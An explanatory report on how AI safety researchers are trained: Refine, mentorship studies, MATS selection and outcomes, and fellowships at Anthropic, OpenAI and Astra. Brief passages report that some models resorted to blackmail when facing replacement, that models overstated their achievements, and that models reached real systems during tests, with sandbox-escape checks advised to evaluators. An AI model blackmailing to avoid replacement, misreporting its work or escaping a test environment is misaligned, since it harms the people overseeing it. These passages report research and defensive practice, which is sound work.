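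Shimi was looking for conceptual researchers, who try to work out what the alignment problem is and what would count as solving it, mostly by argument rather than experiment. The programme was a fully paid three-month fellowship in London, at the offices of Conjecture, the AI company where he worked. Participants didn't have to contribute to Conjecture's research, and Shimi didn't want them to develop his ideas either.

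In the first month they were to study the main approaches to alignment and the assumptions behind each. In the other two months they would come up with ideas of their own, test them, and drop or change the ones that failed. Ideally, each participant would finish with one idea promising enough for someone to fund for another six months. Shimi gave feedback but didn't assign projects. He thought previous experience in the field speeds up learning but can also narrow a newcomer's sense of which ideas are worth considering.

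Shimi (2022), in *What I Learned Running Refine*, gave the programme zero out of five against its original aim. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but these did not differ radically from existing approaches. A third was still working out an idea. A fourth had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and the fifth felt they needed more training before working on alignment directly.

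Organisers rarely publish such blunt assessments of their own programmes, and he also recorded what had gone well. The participants published about 25 posts in total. Several alignment researchers told him that participants understood the problem deeply by the end, though some participants had already been working in the field and other researchers were critical. In the leaving survey, everyone said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would otherwise have done. People who have just spent three paid months with a supportive group tend to give answers like these, so the survey is weaker evidence than the score.

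Shimi blamed the score partly on recruitment. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities where interest in AI safety is common. As a result, the applicants were much alike, and he had no real chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected harder for people who could generate ideas, admit mistakes and cope with the insecurity of independent work. Each participant needed to improve in at least one of these areas or be more ready to start on alignment straight away.

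In hindsight, he would also have taught more, with a quick tour of the best current research, explicit exercises, and an early period spent finding as many holes as possible in existing accounts of the problem. Participants did learn to understand alignment well, but only towards the end, so he had used much of his feedback to translate their ideas into relevant ones. Wentworth had likewise concluded that he gave a beginner too much freedom too soon. Two small programmes don't prove that beginners need more structure, but it is striking that Shimi came to want it after setting out to avoid steering people.

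### What nought out of five can show

Five people are too few to measure how often something rare happens. If one participant in ten would normally start a radically new line of research, no one in a group of five would do so 59% of the time. Even if the true rate were 45%, about one group in twenty would have no one who did.

A later commenter thought Shimi had been too harsh. The commenter argued that even a very well-run programme would rarely produce a new direction, and that the most common success would be a variation on an existing approach. On that view, the two participants with their own ideas count as a good result. The commenter also thought three months was clearly too short, and Shimi did judge the participants within weeks of the programme's end.

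The more serious gap is the lack of a comparison. Refine was supposed to produce more original researchers than apprenticeship does, but nobody had counted how many apprentices start new lines of research. A reader asked Shimi about such figures for SERI MATS (now MATS) or similar programmes, and he didn't know of any.

Shimi did not run a second group. He said that doing it properly would take more effort, that SERI MATS was already training conceptual researchers well, and that he could contribute more through his own research at Conjecture. He had also come to doubt the aim of training people to find new approaches, because it left the hardest question, what would actually solve alignment, to the next generation. He now preferred to work on that question himself. By November 2025, the AI Alignment Forum's *Refine* page described the programme in the past tense.

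### Whether apprentices inherit their mentors' research

None of this answers Shimi's objection to apprenticeship. He gave up on Refine without concluding that apprentices are good at starting new research, and there are strong reasons to think they aren't. Mentors can most easily supervise work they know well. Trainees have only a few months to produce something and often need their mentor's reference to get their next job, so they have good reason to choose a project that already makes sense to the mentor. They may also absorb the mentor's view of which questions are silly without either of them noticing.

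How much this matters depends on how many approaches the field needs. A 2023 open letter to the organisers of SERI MATS took the opposite view from Shimi, suggesting that five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or even fewer, would be about right for the people and time available. It argued that a few scientifically sound approaches, used together, would cover most of what people value. It also argued that most of the effort should go into existing approaches, because developers are more likely to adopt one that already has researchers behind it.

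The same writer wanted trainees to have a broader education, with more seminars on the philosophy of science, research methods and strategy, and suggested inviting philosophers of mind. This is compatible with his view on numbers, because a trainee who understands why scientific theories fail can usefully criticise her mentor's approach without founding a rival one.

One of MATS's directors replied that the programme already did much of this. Besides weekly meetings with a mentor, trainees had seminars and regular one-to-one help from staff with research strategy and getting unstuck. The programme wanted them to read widely, then pursue one question in depth, and also to practise thinking originally. It had held several strategy workshops the previous winter and planned workshops on originality for that summer. The director said that MATS did not try to maximise originality, but he personally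 saw some chance that alignment would need a radically new approach. The letter's writer was largely satisfied, and said that little of this had been visible from outside.

The exchange shows that a programme can give trainees sources of judgement besides their mentor, but not whether a few workshops can outweigh months of daily work on the mentor's own project. A participant in the 2021–22 pilot commented under Shimi's retrospective that the pilot had been more open-ended than later rounds, which were more like apprenticeships. He had found the openness helpful, but hadn't decided whether the change was for the worse.

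The objection matters much less for engineers. A company that needs someone to check evaluation results will usually be glad if the newcomer works the way her mentor does, provided the mentor is good. Engineers risk copying bad habits, but a researcher can copy excellent ones and still spend years on the wrong question.

### Scientists who left their mentors' topics

Older sciences have trained researchers by apprenticeship for long enough that their later careers can be studied. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published almost 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. The study used records of doctoral theses, supplemented by volunteers' databases, to identify who had supervised whom.

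As with residency programmes, the best mentors may attract the best students. Ma and colleagues therefore compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with mentors who had seemed equally good at the time but didn't win. They matched the two groups on 11 characteristics, including field, gender, university rank, number of students and yearly citations, up to the year of the first prize. Students couldn't have known who would win, so both groups should have attracted similar people.

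The first jobs of the two sets of students support this. About 5% of each set went to universities in the top rank, and about 65% to those in the next. Later, students of the future prizewinners were 5.2 times as likely as the other students to win a prize and 4.4 times as likely to join America's National Academy of Sciences. After the researchers allowed for other differences, such as the students' co-authors and citations, the figures fell to 2.1 and 1.4. Good mentoring might raise a student's citations, so the lower figures could understate its effect.

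For about ten years after graduation, the future prizewinners' students averaged fewer citations than the other group, 28 a year against 37, and overtook them only later. A comparison after five years would have favoured the wrong mentors. Most AI safety programmes are only a few years old, too new to have results on that timescale.

Ma and colleagues also found that protégés did better when they studied different topics from their mentors and coauthored a smaller share of their papers with them. The researchers were surprised, because people often expect the next star to take over a mentor's successful topic. Mentors seem to expect this too. When an earlier survey cited in the paper asked 62 highly productive academics to name their most successful protégés, they overwhelmingly chose people whose careers were almost identical to their own.

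Protégés who co-author more with their mentors have lower odds of winning a prize, but the size of the effect is unclear. According to the paper's text, the log odds are 1.5 lower for a protégé who writes every paper with the mentor than for one who writes none with the mentor, which would cut the odds to about a fifth. The regression table has coefficients of around −3, which would cut them to about a twentieth if the scale is the same.

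The finding on topics is also much weaker evidence than the comparison of mentors. The researchers matched mentors with one another, but didn't match protégés who left their mentor's topic with similar protégés who stayed. The most able protégés may be the most likely to leave. Someone with a long career will also write more papers without an old supervisor than someone who drops out early, and will have more time to win prizes. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that prize committees may also count joint papers against a protégé because they make her look less independent.

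In Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, Uzzi concluded from the study that it was up to mentees to take their mentor's tacit knowledge and break new ground with it. This may be good advice, but a correlation can't show that the protégés who stayed would have done better by leaving.

The study also can't show what happens to people who never have a mentor, since every protégé in it had one. If anything, it suggests a sequence in which newcomers learn the craft on someone else's topic and move to their own later. Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues (2018), in *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers*, studied 18,856 biomedical researchers and found that postdoctoral mentors contributed more to their success than doctoral supervisors did. A second mentor may therefore matter a great deal, although by then researchers can also choose their mentors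 more carefully.

Refine's participants had three months to do what these scientists did over many years. Shimi's objection applies more strongly to a short programme than to a doctorate, because a fellow may need another job before she has had time to move beyond her first project.

### The projects that mentors offer now

Most newcomers to AI safety research now start on a mentor's project. For *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (December 2026), Garg collected the projects and research streams that mentors had listed publicly at MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. He had been applying for such places himself, mostly without success. He labelled each entry by theme and treated it as a senior researcher's bet on what is worth studying, so the collection gives some idea of which topics newcomers are working on.

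The field does concentrate on one kind of method. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that over 80% of full-time AI safety researchers do empirical work, mostly experiments on language models, and that most fellowship teams do too. The figure is not a count, but if it is roughly right, less than a fifth of researchers work on theory, and the sort of person Shimi wanted is still rare.

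Lists like the ones Garg used probably make mentors' interests look narrower than they are. A mentor who has only a few months with a beginner will offer a project the beginner can finish, and may keep her more unusual ideas for herself. A list can also fail to show whether a project has room for one person or five.

Above all, a list of projects can't show what trainees do afterwards. A fellow who spends three months on her mentor's experiment might continue it for a decade, change topics the following year or leave the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* presents data on more than 600 former fellows, though over 200 of them come from MATS and only 11 from IAPS, a policy institute. It suggests using the data to find out how many still work in AI safety one to three years later. To test directly whether apprentices in AI safety stay with their mentors' topics, researchers could also compare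 each fellow's first project with her later papers, as Ma and colleagues did for scientists.

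## MATS: mentored research in cohorts

MATS is a non-profit programme that admits newcomers to AI safety in groups and gives each newcomer a mentor for about three months. It started in late 2021 and has offices in Berkeley and London. Wentworth taught at MATS after his experiment with Aysajan. The name originally stood for ML Alignment & Theory Scholars and now stands for Machine Alignment Transparency and Security. MATS pays its trainees, whom it calls fellows, and provides housing and weekday meals so that they can work full time.

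MATS is a mentored placement rather than shadowing, because fellows do the work themselves. Most are learning to do research, though some build evaluations or monitors, as AI safety engineers do.

### From application to offer

Suppose a software engineer wants to learn to build evaluations and join the MATS cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. MATS has seven tracks, including Empirical (mostly experiments on AI models), Theory and Biosecurity. Each track contains several streams, each with a research agenda and one or more mentors. She applies to the Empirical track by 6 September 2026. The form takes a few hours and requires two long answers, two referees and a 20-minute reasoning test. She may not use a language model to write any of it.

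Applicants to the empirical track who pass this stage take one or two standard assessments of their technical skill and research taste. The coding test lasts three to five hours. Applicants who do well enough then apply to particular streams and rank them. Applicants to the other tracks go straight to choosing streams.

Her first choice might be a stream led by Alexandra Souly and Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before companies release them. One example project in MATS's *UK AISI Alignment Red Team* concerns models that exaggerate what they have achieved on long, difficult tasks. A fellow would build an evaluation that compares a model's actions with its final report.

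In October, mentors read the applications to their streams, often interview applicants or set them a further test, and then rank the ones they want. MATS combines these rankings with the applicants' own and sends each successful applicant a single offer by mid-November. The national match for American surgical residents also combines rankings from both sides, but training programmes rank the applicants rather than individual mentors.

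Mentors have this much say because MATS thinks they are the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. But mentors may prefer people who already think as they do, which would strengthen apprentices' tendency to inherit their mentors' agendas.

### One hour in forty

A fellow works 40 hours a week and, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, should expect to spend at least one of those hours with her mentor. The two also exchange messages between meetings. The scheduled time varies considerably between streams, as these examples from MATS's *Summer 2026*, MATS's *Autumn 2026* and the AISI stream's page show.

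| Stream | Scheduled time with a mentor each week | Other help |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Research Center (theory) | At least 1 hour, and often 2 to 3 | About a quarter of the fellow's time goes on working with other researchers or learning about their work |
| AISI alignment red team | 1 to 2 hours, one to one | Guidance on choosing and scoping a project |
| Agent foundations (theory) | 1 hour one to one, plus a 2-hour group meeting | Outside collaborators may join the group |
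| Science of scheming (deceptive behaviour in models) | 1 hour | Replies to messages, usually within a day, and extra calls when a fellow is stuck |
| AI and biosecurity | Two half-hour meetings | The mentor does not debug code |
| Pandemic modelling | 30 to 60 minutes | Roughly weekly help from a postdoctoral researcher or doctoral student |

A fellow who meets her mentor for one hour a week gets 12 hours of scheduled time with her mentor over the programme. By comparison, the Glasgow physicists worked alongside Chekhov for about 90 hours in one week. A trainee air traffic controller has a certified controller beside her whenever she learns a new position on live traffic.

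This limits what she can learn. In a weekly meeting, her mentor sees her results and hears her reasoning but doesn't watch her work. If she trusts her checking program too readily, he may not find out unless they read some transcripts together. She also doesn't see how he works when he is stuck on his own research. The Alignment Research Center's fellows work in its offices and spend many more hours with its researchers, which is closer to an apprenticeship.

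Streams differ in how fellows get their projects. In Anthropic's stream, researchers pitch projects at the beginning, and fellows have about a week to try some out before they submit their preferences. They start on their assigned projects in the second week. In a stream that builds tests of AI for cyber defence, the mentors set the direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. Wentworth came to think he should have chosen Aysajan's early problems for him, and most of these mentors at least narrow the choice.

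By the middle of the programme, the engineer might spend most of Monday and Tuesday running her evaluation on three models. On Wednesday she shows her mentor that one of them overstates what it has done in 30% of runs. He asks how she knows that the model could tell it had failed, and she realises that in many of those runs it couldn't. She spends the rest of the week separating the runs where the model was mistaken from those where it misrepresented its work. She also eats with the other fellows, attends a seminar and perhaps gives a short talk.

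### What research managers do

MATS employs research managers to help with the parts of supervision that need less subject expertise. They meet most fellows and mentors every week. MATS (2026) describes a flexible job that includes checking on progress, commenting on research plans, helping with stalled projects, and advising on productivity, publication and careers.

If an engineer has spent two weeks on a test that keeps crashing, her research manager may notice before her mentor does. The manager might suggest simplifying the test or asking another fellow who has had the same problem. Her mentor would still have to judge whether the simpler test measured anything useful.

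Fellows and mentors say that research management helps, though their estimates are rough. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues report that the median fellow thought it had increased how much they accomplished by 10% and saved them 10 productive hours. Ten hours is only about 2.5% of a ten-week programme, so most of the benefit must have come from using the other hours better. The median mentor reported saving four hours, a useful amount for someone who may spend only ten or twenty hours with a fellow. However, most of the mentors were new to MATS and had no earlier cohort to compare it with.

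Fellows also have two fixed milestones. They usually submit a research plan partway through, and at the end they present their work at a symposium attended by others in the field.

### Six to twelve months more

Fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, during which MATS pays $7,680 a month, up from $6,400 in the main programme. They need their mentor's endorsement, and reviewers assess each fellow's two milestones without knowing whose work they are reading. About 80% of those who apply get in, and about 75% of all fellows continue.

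Most of the time fellows spend at MATS comes after the first 12 weeks. If three-quarters of a cohort stay for another 26 weeks, the extension adds an average of 19.5 weeks per fellow, or about 62% of the total. MATS itself estimates roughly 60%, or more if many people take the full year. Someone who takes the shortest extension spends nearly nine months at MATS but has close supervision for only the first three. MATS expects extension fellows to work with a high degree of autonomy.

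The extension used to last four months. In its retrospective on the April to July 2024 extension, MATS reports that fellows felt they had only begun to build momentum during the ten-week main programme and were far from having publishable results. They saw less of their mentors during the extension, and research managers became more useful.

Fellows also had to work out a lot by trial and error. They struggled more often with research methods and the details of machine learning code than with basic programming. Most accepted this as a normal part of research, but others wanted more technical mentoring or pair programming, in which two people write code together. Pair programming is one of the easiest ways to let a trainee see how an expert thinks, but an hour a week with a mentor leaves little time for it.

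In one case, new fellows set out to extend a former fellow's research without first getting in touch, though an early conversation could have helped. A programme with several hundred alumni can arrange such conversations with little effort.

### How the Residency differs

In August 2026 MATS opened applications for a second scheme, the MATS Residency. It lasts 6 to 24 months and pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year, according to MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk*. It will take up to 30 people a year, and the first residents will start in early 2027.

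A MATS Resident is an experienced researcher who pursues her own agenda, so the position has little in common with a surgical residency despite its name. She has access to advisors from AI companies and government institutes, whom MATS describes as "a resource, not a line of oversight".

She works in blocks of about 12 weeks. At the end of each, as MATS's *How it works* explains, she submits her results and her aims for the next block to a panel of staff and advisors, who give feedback and may recommend whether support should continue. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* sets out three tracks:

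- Bridge is for experienced people from other fields, such as a cybersecurity specialist or a professor on sabbatical, who need time to build a record in AI safety.
- Anchor is for independent safety researchers who want a staff post for one or two years.
- Incubation is for people starting a new research agenda, and perhaps an organisation to pursue it.

Bridge is the closest of these to training, with an orientation week and help finding a job, but MATS says it is not for people new to research. The Residency lasts at least six months, the length most often suggested for a shadowing scheme, but a beginner couldn't use that time to learn the job alongside someone who already does it.

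Incubation takes up Refine's abandoned aim of producing new approaches to alignment. MATS will look for people with a research record and give them up to two years, whereas Refine took less experienced people for three months. If Incubation does better, it will be hard to tell whether the extra time or the choice of people made the difference.

### Growth since 2023

In winter 2023–24, the fifth time MATS ran, 429 people applied and 63 took part. Rocket and colleagues give the number of mentors as 20 in one place and 23 in another. For summer 2026, MATS planned its largest cohort so far, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

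The number of fellows in a cohort has roughly doubled in two and a half years, while the number of mentors has at least quadrupled. Fellows don't necessarily get more attention, because mentors in the larger streams share projects. One fellow may have two or three mentors, some of whom attend only the project meetings. In its *Program Overview* from an earlier ten-week programme, MATS promised about one to two hours a week with a mentor. Fellows can now expect at least one hour a week.

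MATS also announced a move from two cohorts a year to three, which included its first autumn programme in 2026. That programme lasted 10 weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, instead of the 12 planned for winter. MATS's total count of participants rose from 446 fellows in December 2025 to 631 alumni by August 2026.

Competition for places has increased even faster. MATS accepted about a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first open round, and 15% in winter 2023–24. By 2025 it accepted about 4% of everyone who applied, or about 7% of those who finished every stage. If the rate was similar in 2026, roughly 1,700 to 3,000 people would have applied for the 120 summer places.

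Funding, as well as mentors' time, has limited MATS's growth. In winter 2023–24, MATS couldn't afford as many fellows as its mentors wanted. It had cut the stipend from $40 an hour to $30 after a survey of alumni suggested that most would have taken part for less, and the savings paid for about 18 more fellows. The 2027 stipend is back at $40 an hour, or $1,600 for a 40-hour week.

### Whether the selection picks the right people

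MATS would rather reject a strong applicant than admit a weak one, because it considers mentors' time its scarcest resource. It also believes that most of its impact comes from a few exceptional people, so distinguishing between very good applicants matters more than excluding poor ones.

A general coding test does this badly. In winter 2023–24, 40% of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15% of applicants, and MATS turned down some people with perfect scores. MATS could afford to test only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants. One mentor rejected a perfect scorer and a near-perfect scorer, but later told a survey of wishing the applicants had more programming experience.

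Neel Nanda, a mentor who works on interpretability (finding out how a model produces its answers), used a longer trial. He admitted 30 people to a month of remote training that ended in a short research project, and took 10 of them into the main programme. This is closer to how hospitals and control rooms judge trainees, because he could see people do a small version of the job. It also takes up a month for everyone, including the 20 who don't get in. Most applicants now have to show some earlier work instead. The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, an interview with the MATS director Ryan Kidd, describes a tangible piece of research as effectively required.

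MATS does not appear to have published any analysis of whether applicants with higher scores later get higher ratings from their mentors. This would be especially useful for the new assessment of research taste, since experienced researchers disagree about which questions are worth asking, and a standard test of taste may only measure agreement with whoever wrote it.

The check is also hard because mentors rate only the people who got in. Suppose scores and later ratings would have a correlation of 0.5 across all applicants, which is high for a selection test. If MATS admitted the top 5% on that score alone, the correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.2, because their scores would be similar. In a cohort of 60, a correlation that small could easily be due to chance. A weak correlation would therefore not show that the test was useless, and MATS would need to combine several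 cohorts to learn much.

Mentors' ratings are also flawed, because mentors rate people they chose themselves and have no reason to use the scale in the same way. MATS staff have said that ratings and coding scores rose as the programme grew. A critic replied that this could be because more of the mentors now want people who are good at machine learning, and the staff member who had cited the ratings largely agreed. Someone could therefore get excellent ratings for running experiments quickly and still have poor judgement about which experiments matter.

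### What fellows and mentors report

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors assessed 56 of the 63 fellows. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI company's safety team, and 16% could found a research organisation. Rocket and colleagues published these predictions without checking them against what the fellows went on to do.

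Fellows rated the mentoring 8.1 out of 10, and 38% called it the most valuable part of the programme. On ten-point scales, they judged that their breadth of knowledge had improved by an average of 1.9 points, their technical depth by 1.5 and their research taste by 1.35. People are poor judges of their own taste, but the order is plausible. Fellows can learn what others in the field are working on in ten weeks, but they don't have time to find out whether their own research question was a good one.

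The retrospective on the 2024 extension followed people for longer, but only some of the 36 fellows responded. Sixteen, most of them based in London, answered a survey at the end, and 18 took part in a survey and interviews about five months later. Of those 18, 11 were working full time on AI safety, four were doing some work related to it, and three were unemployed.

We don't know how many of the other half of the cohort were working full time on AI safety. The share for the whole cohort would be 31% if none of them were and 81% if all of them were. People who have found a good job may be more willing to answer, so 61% is more likely to be too high than too low.

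"Working on AI safety" can also mean doing independent research, as a third of the respondents were, or a doctorate, as 22% were. Independent research may depend on short grants. Almost all the respondents had wanted to join an existing organisation, and many had hoped for a job at one of the leading AI companies. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join one of these companies and succeeded. One person got a technical job at such a company, but not in safety.

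At least 60% of respondents to the first survey were concerned about their technical readiness, including the three to five years of engineering experience that some employers ask for. A fellow who spends a few months on a research project comes away with a paper to show, but she may get little practice maintaining a system that other people depend on.

These fellows were looking for work in 2024, and AI companies have grown a lot since then, so the results are a better guide to what the programme left out than to a current fellow's chances of getting a job.

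### The claim that 80% stay in the field

The most quoted result is that about 80% of MATS alumni work in AI safety. In 2025 MATS reported this figure for alumni who had graduated before that year, and in January 2026 it reported roughly the same figure for alumni in general. By August 2026 it was reporting 75% for those who had graduated before 2026.

The figure may be lower because recent fellows have found it harder to get work, because some earlier ones have left the field, or because MATS has changed how it counts. MATS gives no method or response rate with the 75%, so readers can't tell how it traced people, what it did about those it couldn't find, or whether someone on a three-month grant counts the same as someone with a permanent job.

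Even a perfect count wouldn't show how much MATS contributed. Its applicants already want to work in AI safety, and it accepts those with the best records, whom employers would also prefer. Hospital residency programmes present the same difficulty in telling talent from training.

Rocket and colleagues asked fellows what they would most likely have done that winter without MATS. About 24% said independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% said alignment research with a mentor, and 21% said working for a technology company outside alignment. So perhaps a third of the cohort would have been doing this kind of research anyway. If the fellows guessed correctly, the answers suggest that MATS changed what many of the others did that winter, but don't show what anyone would have been doing two years later.

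Several alumni credit MATS with more than a job. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, has said that Apollo almost certainly wouldn't exist without the programme, because its founders got to know and trust one another there. His account is believable and specific, and describes a benefit that an employment survey would miss. It supports bringing people together in cohorts, but is less informative about what the founders learned from their mentors.

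### A comparison MATS could make

MATS could measure its effect by making a few admissions decisions at random. Rocket and colleagues describe the applicants who just miss a place as generally quite talented. When a mentor can't choose between two applicants for the last place in a stream, MATS could toss a coin, then find out what both are doing two years later.

If 75% of the coin-toss winners and 50% of the losers were working in AI safety, about 60 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With three cohorts a year, MATS could reach that number in one year with about 20 tosses per cohort. It would have to follow up the people it rejected as carefully as its own alumni, and perhaps pay them to reply.

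Some of the losers would get into another fellowship or reapply to MATS, which encourages reapplications. The comparison would then measure the value of getting into MATS on the first attempt, rather than the value of having a mentor at all. That would still help applicants judge how much a rejection matters.

A second experiment could measure the effect of mentoring more directly. Within a stream whose mentors were willing, MATS could randomly assign some fellows one hour of mentoring a week and others three, with part of the extra time spent working side by side on code or transcripts. Reviewers who didn't know which group a fellow was in could then grade the research plans and final presentations, much as they already do for the extension. Comparing existing streams wouldn't isolate that effect, because a fellow who gets three hours at the Alignment Research Center is also doing different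 work from one who gets 30 minutes on pandemic modelling.

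## Placements with mentors at AI companies

Some MATS mentors work for AI companies, and two of those companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, now run their own fellowships. The fellows mostly do research outside the company's systems rather than work beside the engineers who run its monitors and safeguards, so their experience is closer to a MATS participant's than to a trainee controller's.

### From a pilot of ten to more than 200 fellows

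In 2024, Anthropic planned its Fellows Program as a pilot in which 10 to 15 people would work full time with its researchers for six months from March 2025, without becoming employees. The company had finished about a dozen projects with outside collaborators in the previous year, and had found that even people with little experience could speed up its safety research. It mainly wanted mid-career technical professionals who were changing fields, and hoped each fellow would finish as first or joint first author of a paper.

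By January 2026 Anthropic was running several four-month cohorts a year. In a posting that month, it offered fellows in the United States $3,850 a week, about $15,000 a month for computing, and a possible extension. It also advertised a security track for people who wanted to use AI to defend code and infrastructure.

The aim has since broadened. In March Anthropic still said the purpose was to accelerate safety research, but by May Business Today (2026) was quoting a new aim, to "foster AI research and engineering talent". USC Viterbi (2026) lists five tracks for January 2027: safety, security, machine learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for good results, is one of the main ways developers make models more capable. An Anthropic fellow may now therefore be learning work that has little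 to do with safety.

Anthropic's announcements don't explain why it shortened the fellowship. Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the move to several four-month cohorts a year to the programme's success. That would explain why Anthropic runs more cohorts, but not why each is shorter. Anthropic may have wanted to train more people with the same mentors. A mentor who always has two fellows would take four a year in six-month cohorts and six a year in four-month cohorts. At the 2026 rates, a fellow's stipend and computing would cost about $127,000 for four months, compared with $190,000 for six. But each fellow has a third less time to learn, unless the fellowship is extended.

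### What the published results cover

Anthropic has published several success rates, which cover different groups of fellows.

| Result | When Anthropic reported it | Which fellows it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80% produced papers | From January 2026 | "Previous cohorts" at first, then one earlier cohort |
| Over 40% received a full-time offer | January and March 2026 | "Previous cohorts", so people who started in 2025 |
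| Over 65% published work from their fellowship | Autumn 2026 | Apparently all of the 200 or more fellows since early 2025 |
| Over 35% joined Anthropic to work full time on safety | Autumn 2026 | Past cohorts |

The 80% figure covers fewer people than it first seemed to. The later wording, in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, limits it to a single cohort, which was the first, according to Built In. If that cohort was as small as planned, the figure could represent as few as nine people.

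The 65% that Anthropic reported covers many more people and is probably a better guide. It doesn't necessarily mean that later fellows did worse, because recent fellows have had little time to publish, and a fellow can write a paper that is never published. Some fellows may also have been unable to finish in four months. Anthropic could help settle this by reporting how many fellows in each cohort had published a year after they finished.

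The 40% and 35% figures also measure different things, because some people turn down offers. Neither measures how much the fellows learned. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) puts the acceptance rate near 1.6%, from more than 2,000 applications, compared with about 4% at MATS. Anthropic then watches each fellow work for four months, and must learn far more from that than it would from an interview.

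### How the other placements compare

OpenAI (2026) announced its Safety Fellowship in April as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. The fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, a little under five months, although Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes it as lasting six months.

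The Astra Fellowship is independent of any one company. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, runs it and brings in mentors from several organisations. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship* lists mentors from Redwood Research and Truthful AI, two AI safety organisations. It also lists OpenAI and Anthropic staff, but they mentor through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps to run. Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* describes weekly meetings with a mentor and a research manager, as at MATS.

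| Placement | Length | Mentors | What fellows produce | What they can use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | Anthropic researchers | Usually a paper | Mainly open models and public APIs, with about $15,000 a month for computing |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Just under 5 months | OpenAI staff | A paper, benchmark or dataset | API credits and other support, but no internal systems |
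| Astra, empirical stream | 5 months | Experts at several organisations | Research on a project they choose with a mentor | Up to $15,000 a month for computing |

(An API lets outside programmers send requests to a model without seeing how it works inside. A benchmark is a standard set of tests.)

Past Astra fellows have published an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a Chinese model. Constellation reports that more than 80% of Astra's first cohort now work full time in AI safety. As with MATS, nobody knows how many of them would have done so anyway.

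Anthropic has also created a residency for established technical leaders. cleverhack lists it as a paid research placement lasting between six weeks and six months, with applications due by 22 November 2026. The short notice doesn't specify who would mentor the residents, what they would produce or whether they could use Anthropic's internal systems. Access would matter most to an engineer who already runs large systems elsewhere, because she could learn how Anthropic's safeguards work by helping to run them.

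OpenAI's 2022 residency came closer to an apprenticeship. It lasted six months, and OpenAI paid the residents as salaried employees. They worked on active projects alongside the company's teams, whereas OpenAI's earlier schemes had relied more on a curriculum. One track was for software engineers. The residency wasn't a safety programme, but it shows that an AI company can give newcomers real internal work.

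### What fellows can't practise from outside

Limited access makes little difference to many research projects. In one, Anthropic's fellows tested 16 advanced models in simulated companies where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. The models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's. An outside researcher can build such a test and run it through public APIs.

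Running a safeguard in a product is different from building one for a paper. For example, a fellow could use an open model to build a classifier, a program that reads each request to a model and blocks those that look like attempts to attack a computer network. Showing that it catches 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests might make a good paper.

The same classifier might run in a product that receives a million requests a day, of which one in 10,000 is an attack. It would catch 95 of the 100 attacks but also block about 10,000 harmless requests, so fewer than one alert in a hundred would be real. An engineer has to decide whether to loosen the filter and how to keep reviewers attentive when almost everything they see is harmless. A fellow can calculate these numbers, but she can't see what the false alarms look like or how customers and attackers respond when the filter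 changes.

Experienced staff also find it hard to judge which warnings are real. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that flagged faulty training environments, the sets of tasks on which a model practises. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so some faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have. A newcomer could learn a lot by going through those decisions with the people who made them, but she would need access to the internal records.

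Fellows also work apart from the companies' engineers, so they have little chance to overhear one dealing with an alert. Anthropic's fellows work from home or in shared offices in Berkeley or London, which their mentors visit. OpenAI's fellows can work remotely or use Constellation's building.

Fellows' research can end up in products, so the separation isn't complete. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. The method could block a whole class of attacks after being given a handful of examples. Anthropic calls this work a key component of the safeguards for some of its released models. Inventing a method is still different work from keeping it running every day.

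Outsiders can learn some operational skills from Anthropic's published advice. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, after an outside evaluator's set-up mistakenly gave them internet access. It now asks evaluators to check that the test environment is sealed, and to have the model try to escape from it before the evaluation starts. It also asks them to confirm that each task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task may look for a way round it. Finally, it recommends that the prompt forbid the model to use the internet rather than say the model has no access. In the incidents disclosed in July, models were falsely told they had no access, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they reached were real.

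A fellow could practise all these steps on an open model, though the instructions may leave gaps, as they did with Collins's lasers.

Companies have good reasons to restrict access. Anyone with access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, could copy or leak them, and customers don't expect trainees to read their conversations. Since April 2026 Anthropic has reduced the number of staff and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data. If other companies do the same, outside fellows may get even less access.

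But these reasons don't rule out supervised access. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. A company that can arrange this for evaluators could probably let a few fellows watch its safeguards team at work, if it vetted them and hid customer data.

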